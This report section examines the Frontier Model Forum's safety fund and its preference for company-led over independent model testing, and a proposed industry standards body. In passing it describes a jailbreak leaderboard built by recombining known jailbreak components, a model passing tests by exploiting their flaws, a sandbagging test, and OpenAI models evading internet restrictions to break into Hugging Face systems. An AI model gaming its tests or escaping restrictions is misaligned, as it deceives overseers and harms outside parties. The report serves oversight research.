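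Grantees appear to be fairly free to publish. In the first round, the fund promised to put results on its website. In the second, it favored open-source release and asked applicants to justify any limits on access. It would accept limits where openness might cause harm or compromise privacy. None of the three funding calls gives donors a right to approve or block a paper, but the binding terms are in a grant agreement that successful applicants had to sign.

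Biology is the main exception. Nemesys Insights, a research company, used money from the fund to write roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether models help with bacterial weapons. In June 2025 the Forum was holding back the prompts and the related papers until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results of the laboratory trial that the Forum paid for with Sentinel Bio.

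### A grantee ranks the companies' models

On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI published a ranking of how well four leading models resist jailbreaks. It did not mention the fund in the announcement, and its grant from the fund may have had nothing to do with the ranking. Still, the ranking shows that a grantee can take the Forum's money and publicly embarrass one of the Forum's members.

FAR.AI wanted to know how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into their basic components and built software that recombined them into a huge number of new ones. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such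 as chemistry, biology or hacking, and then estimated the cost of finding one.

No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its software would probably need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either, if one existed. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Grok 4.5, from xAI, which isn't a Forum member, did worst. An attack that worked on it in every field cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

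These prices are only a rough guide to security. FAR.AI tested a sample of attacks, so a model that withstood them may still be vulnerable to an untested method. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who made little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The ranking also supports testing deployed models, because FAR.AI could compare rival products without waiting for an invitation from each company. It is weaker evidence of the fund's independence, because two of the fund's donors ranked highest, and FAR.AI works with several developers and doesn't depend on this one grant. Google's poor result is stronger evidence of independence, since Google helped pay for the fund.

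Newer models have since replaced those in the July ranking. Two of the newer models are covered in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs red teaming competitions. In its November 2026 results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's results can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan measures the chance that an attack succeeds and FAR.AI measures the cost of a reusable attack, but OpenAI's model did better than Google's in both sets of tests.

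## Does the Forum favour testing led by companies over independent testing?

The Forum broadly favours testing led by companies, though it isn't hostile to independent testing. The main evidence is its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which covers how outsiders can check a model or a developer's claims about it. In the Forum's account, a company's own staff first test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage. The Forum values outsiders who bring their own methods, but it leaves the company to decide whether, when and how deeply to involve them.

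### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Forum divides the work of outside assessors into three functions. One of these, confirmation, means checking the company's own tests. If a company reports that its model falls just short of being able to do AI research on its own, an assessor could rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring to see whether the result holds. Assessors can also ask whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a model that solves hacking puzzles could attack a real network, or read the company's whole argument for releasing the model and look for gaps.

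Robustness means examining the same safety claims by different methods. An open-ended assessment uses methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". In adversarial testing, which is closest to red teaming, the assessor tries to break the safeguards, for example by weakening them over a long conversation or by writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation.

Supplementation adds knowledge or staff to the company's team. For example, a virologist might design a test that the company uses internally. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims than about filling gaps in the company's expertise or capacity.

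| Function | Scope | Timing | Access | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The company's existing tests and claims | Company decides | Company decides | The company's, which the assessor repeats or critiques |
| Robustness | Largely the assessor's choice, though company policy defines forbidden content | Company decides before release | Company decides before release | The assessor's |
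| Supplementation | An agreed scope of work | Company decides | Company decides | The assessor's, designed for the company's use |

A company has the most control over testing before it releases a model. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it under the usual customer terms, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard.

OpenAI's GPT-4 exercise was mostly supplementation, because OpenAI recruited the experts for their specialist knowledge. It was also partly adversarial testing, since some of the versions the experts tried had safeguards. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any confirmation, which would have involved checking tests its staff had already run. The experts could choose what to ask the model, but OpenAI set the scope of the exercise and their access.

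The Forum names METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, as an example of open-ended assessment. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent can complete at a given level of reliability. METR sets the tasks, the scoring and the statistical method itself.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.4. At first the model appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

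METR controlled the method but still needed OpenAI's help with other parts of its work. To judge whether a model is deceiving its testers, evaluators may need records of the model's intermediate reasoning. OpenAI has given these to METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. It also asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down interface can make a model look weaker than it is. This is sensible advice, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the method.

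### What the Forum's report includes and omits

Several passages in the report could support the view that the Forum favours company-led testing. The Forum writes that outside assessments "complement" internal processes but "do not replace" them, and that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". It describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", so a company that admits no outsiders hasn't broken any rule. It also allows "internal assessors" to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the testing team, which is odd in a document about third parties.

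Other passages are more favorable to independent testing. The Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the features of an effective assessment. It suggests that assessors may benefit from a model version with limited safety training, which customers don't get. It also suggests that as a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, checking the company's own tests may no longer be enough. Outsiders who see a model for a few weeks can't replace staff who work on it every day, but the Forum never adds that a company's own tests can't replace outside ones either.

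The report doesn't give assessors a right to publish. The Forum wants them to report their results comprehensively, but it doesn't specify that the public should see the results, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. The report also doesn't require companies to act on a finding or explain why they haven't. It sets no minimum time for testing and gives assessors no way to appeal if a company turns them away.

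The Forum acknowledged that its three functions overlapped with established terms and standards for third-party testing, and promised a follow-up publication mapping the functions to those terms and standards. Thirteen months later, in September 2026, its list of publications included no such document.

The mapping would be useful because other researchers use "third party" more narrowly than the Forum does. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by a company's staff, second-party evaluation by people it contracts, and third-party evaluation by people independent of it. By these definitions, the GPT-4 experts would probably count as second-party evaluators, as would most people doing supplementation. A company could therefore use third-party assessment in the Forum's sense without allowing any independent testing.

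### The case against company-led testing

Most of the criticism concerns how AI companies in general treat outside testers, not the Forum. Feffer and colleagues did discuss the Forum directly when they complained that definitions of red teaming are vague. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes much more rigorous outside checks, also mentions the Forum, but describes its "initial best practices" as a positive development. The general criticism of companies applies to the Forum to the extent that its guidance supports what they already do.

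One objection is that companies choose their own testers. They can avoid difficult ones, and testers who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones often worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. These findings don't prove that anyone softened a result, and the data cover only what companies and evaluators disclosed.

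Companies also control access and can withdraw it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Companies also frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators the access to reassess them.

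In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models among the gaps in regulation. The month before, Aswad (2026) had questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

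The public has little say in what counts as harm. The Forum suggests giving adversarial testers a policy that defines acceptable and unacceptable content, and the developer will usually have written the policy. When the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5, it tested the jailbreak on malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. Few people would dispute that malware is harmful, but they might well disagree with OpenAI about political bias or emotional dependence on a chatbot, where a company's policy could permit what many users object to.

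Finally, shared industry norms may displace stricter rules. The Forum wrote in August 2025 that it was not prescribing standards. Less than six weeks later, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draw on the Forum's reports, including the one on third-party assessments, for guidance on testing advanced AI. It also wanted the agency to feed its draft into international standards.

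A description of what companies already do could in this way come to define what they should do. But the comment shows no sign that the Forum wanted to block anything stricter. The Forum asked for guidance that would extend established standards without replacing them.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

A company can admit independent testers and then ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, attempts to measure how often companies respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

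The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers. Each described what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, so companies can't easily dismiss them. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

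A company counted as having responded only if it documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting the people who found the problem, would count as not having responded. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%, but outsiders can't distinguish an unannounced fix from no fix.

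Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up could make companies more consistent. The Forum could adopt a modest version of these mechanisms without waiting for a law, by recommending that members reply publicly to each serious finding once it is safe.

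### The case for company control

Security is the most obvious reason for companies to control access. A model without safeguards could do harm if it leaked, and an assessor's notes on how to break a model would be useful to criminals. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. People outside the industry share the concern. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of different kinds of access and how to reduce them. Security is a good reason to vet assessors and delay publishing some details, but a weaker reason for the company to do the vetting, since a government institute could do it instead.

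The Forum also says that few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and deeply knowledgeable about a dangerous subject. Repeating a company's full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Requiring several independent assessments of every model might produce many poor ones. But companies face the same shortage of experts, so they need outsiders to supplement their own testing.

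The testing methods are also immature. There are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so results can vary widely with the setup. When the UK AI Security Institute let a model use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) instead of 10 million on a simulated network, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

Even a reassuring result can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its deployment. It didn't, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. A regulator who required a particular testing method now might choose a bad one. The same uncertainty affects tests that companies run themselves, so it isn't a reason to prefer either company-led or independent testing.

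The best reply is that companies already give outsiders a good deal of access. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems.

Some independent evaluators now work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements that give them much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. Evaluators have also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders who could only question a finished chatbot would have learned little about the incident.

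These examples show that some companies are more open than the Forum's cautious wording might suggest. They also show that giving outside testers deep access is practical, which weakens the case against requiring it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

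Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had initially wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Hassabis's proposal also included federal oversight.

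The plan that followed has no role for the government. On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李 gives a fuller account of the reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to the article, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

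Unlike the Forum, the Authority would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. Certification could weaken the objection that companies choose their own testers, because a company would have to choose from a list that it didn't write alone. But the three companies would still have created the Authority, and its independence would depend on who ran and funded it.

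The comparison with FINRA is also less reassuring than it sounds. American law requires most stockbroking firms to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that already tests some. Membership is also undecided, but the group doesn't expect Meta or many developers of open-source models to take part in the first round of assessments. The Authority's standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough.

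Possible leaders include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is a candidate for scientific adviser. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. No launch appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

Some commentators want standards and audits from outside government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, noted that standard-setting and professional organizations already cover everything from building materials to electronic products. He reasoned that it would be hard to explain why so many of these bodies exist if lawsuits and penalties after the fact were enough.

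Neither argument requires the largest developers to be in charge. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they would protect. Some people in the industry share his worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

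Others doubt that any voluntary body would be enough. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings Institution article, that companies' decisions should be made to serve the public interest. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work was skeptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up a new organization, which may not solve the problem.
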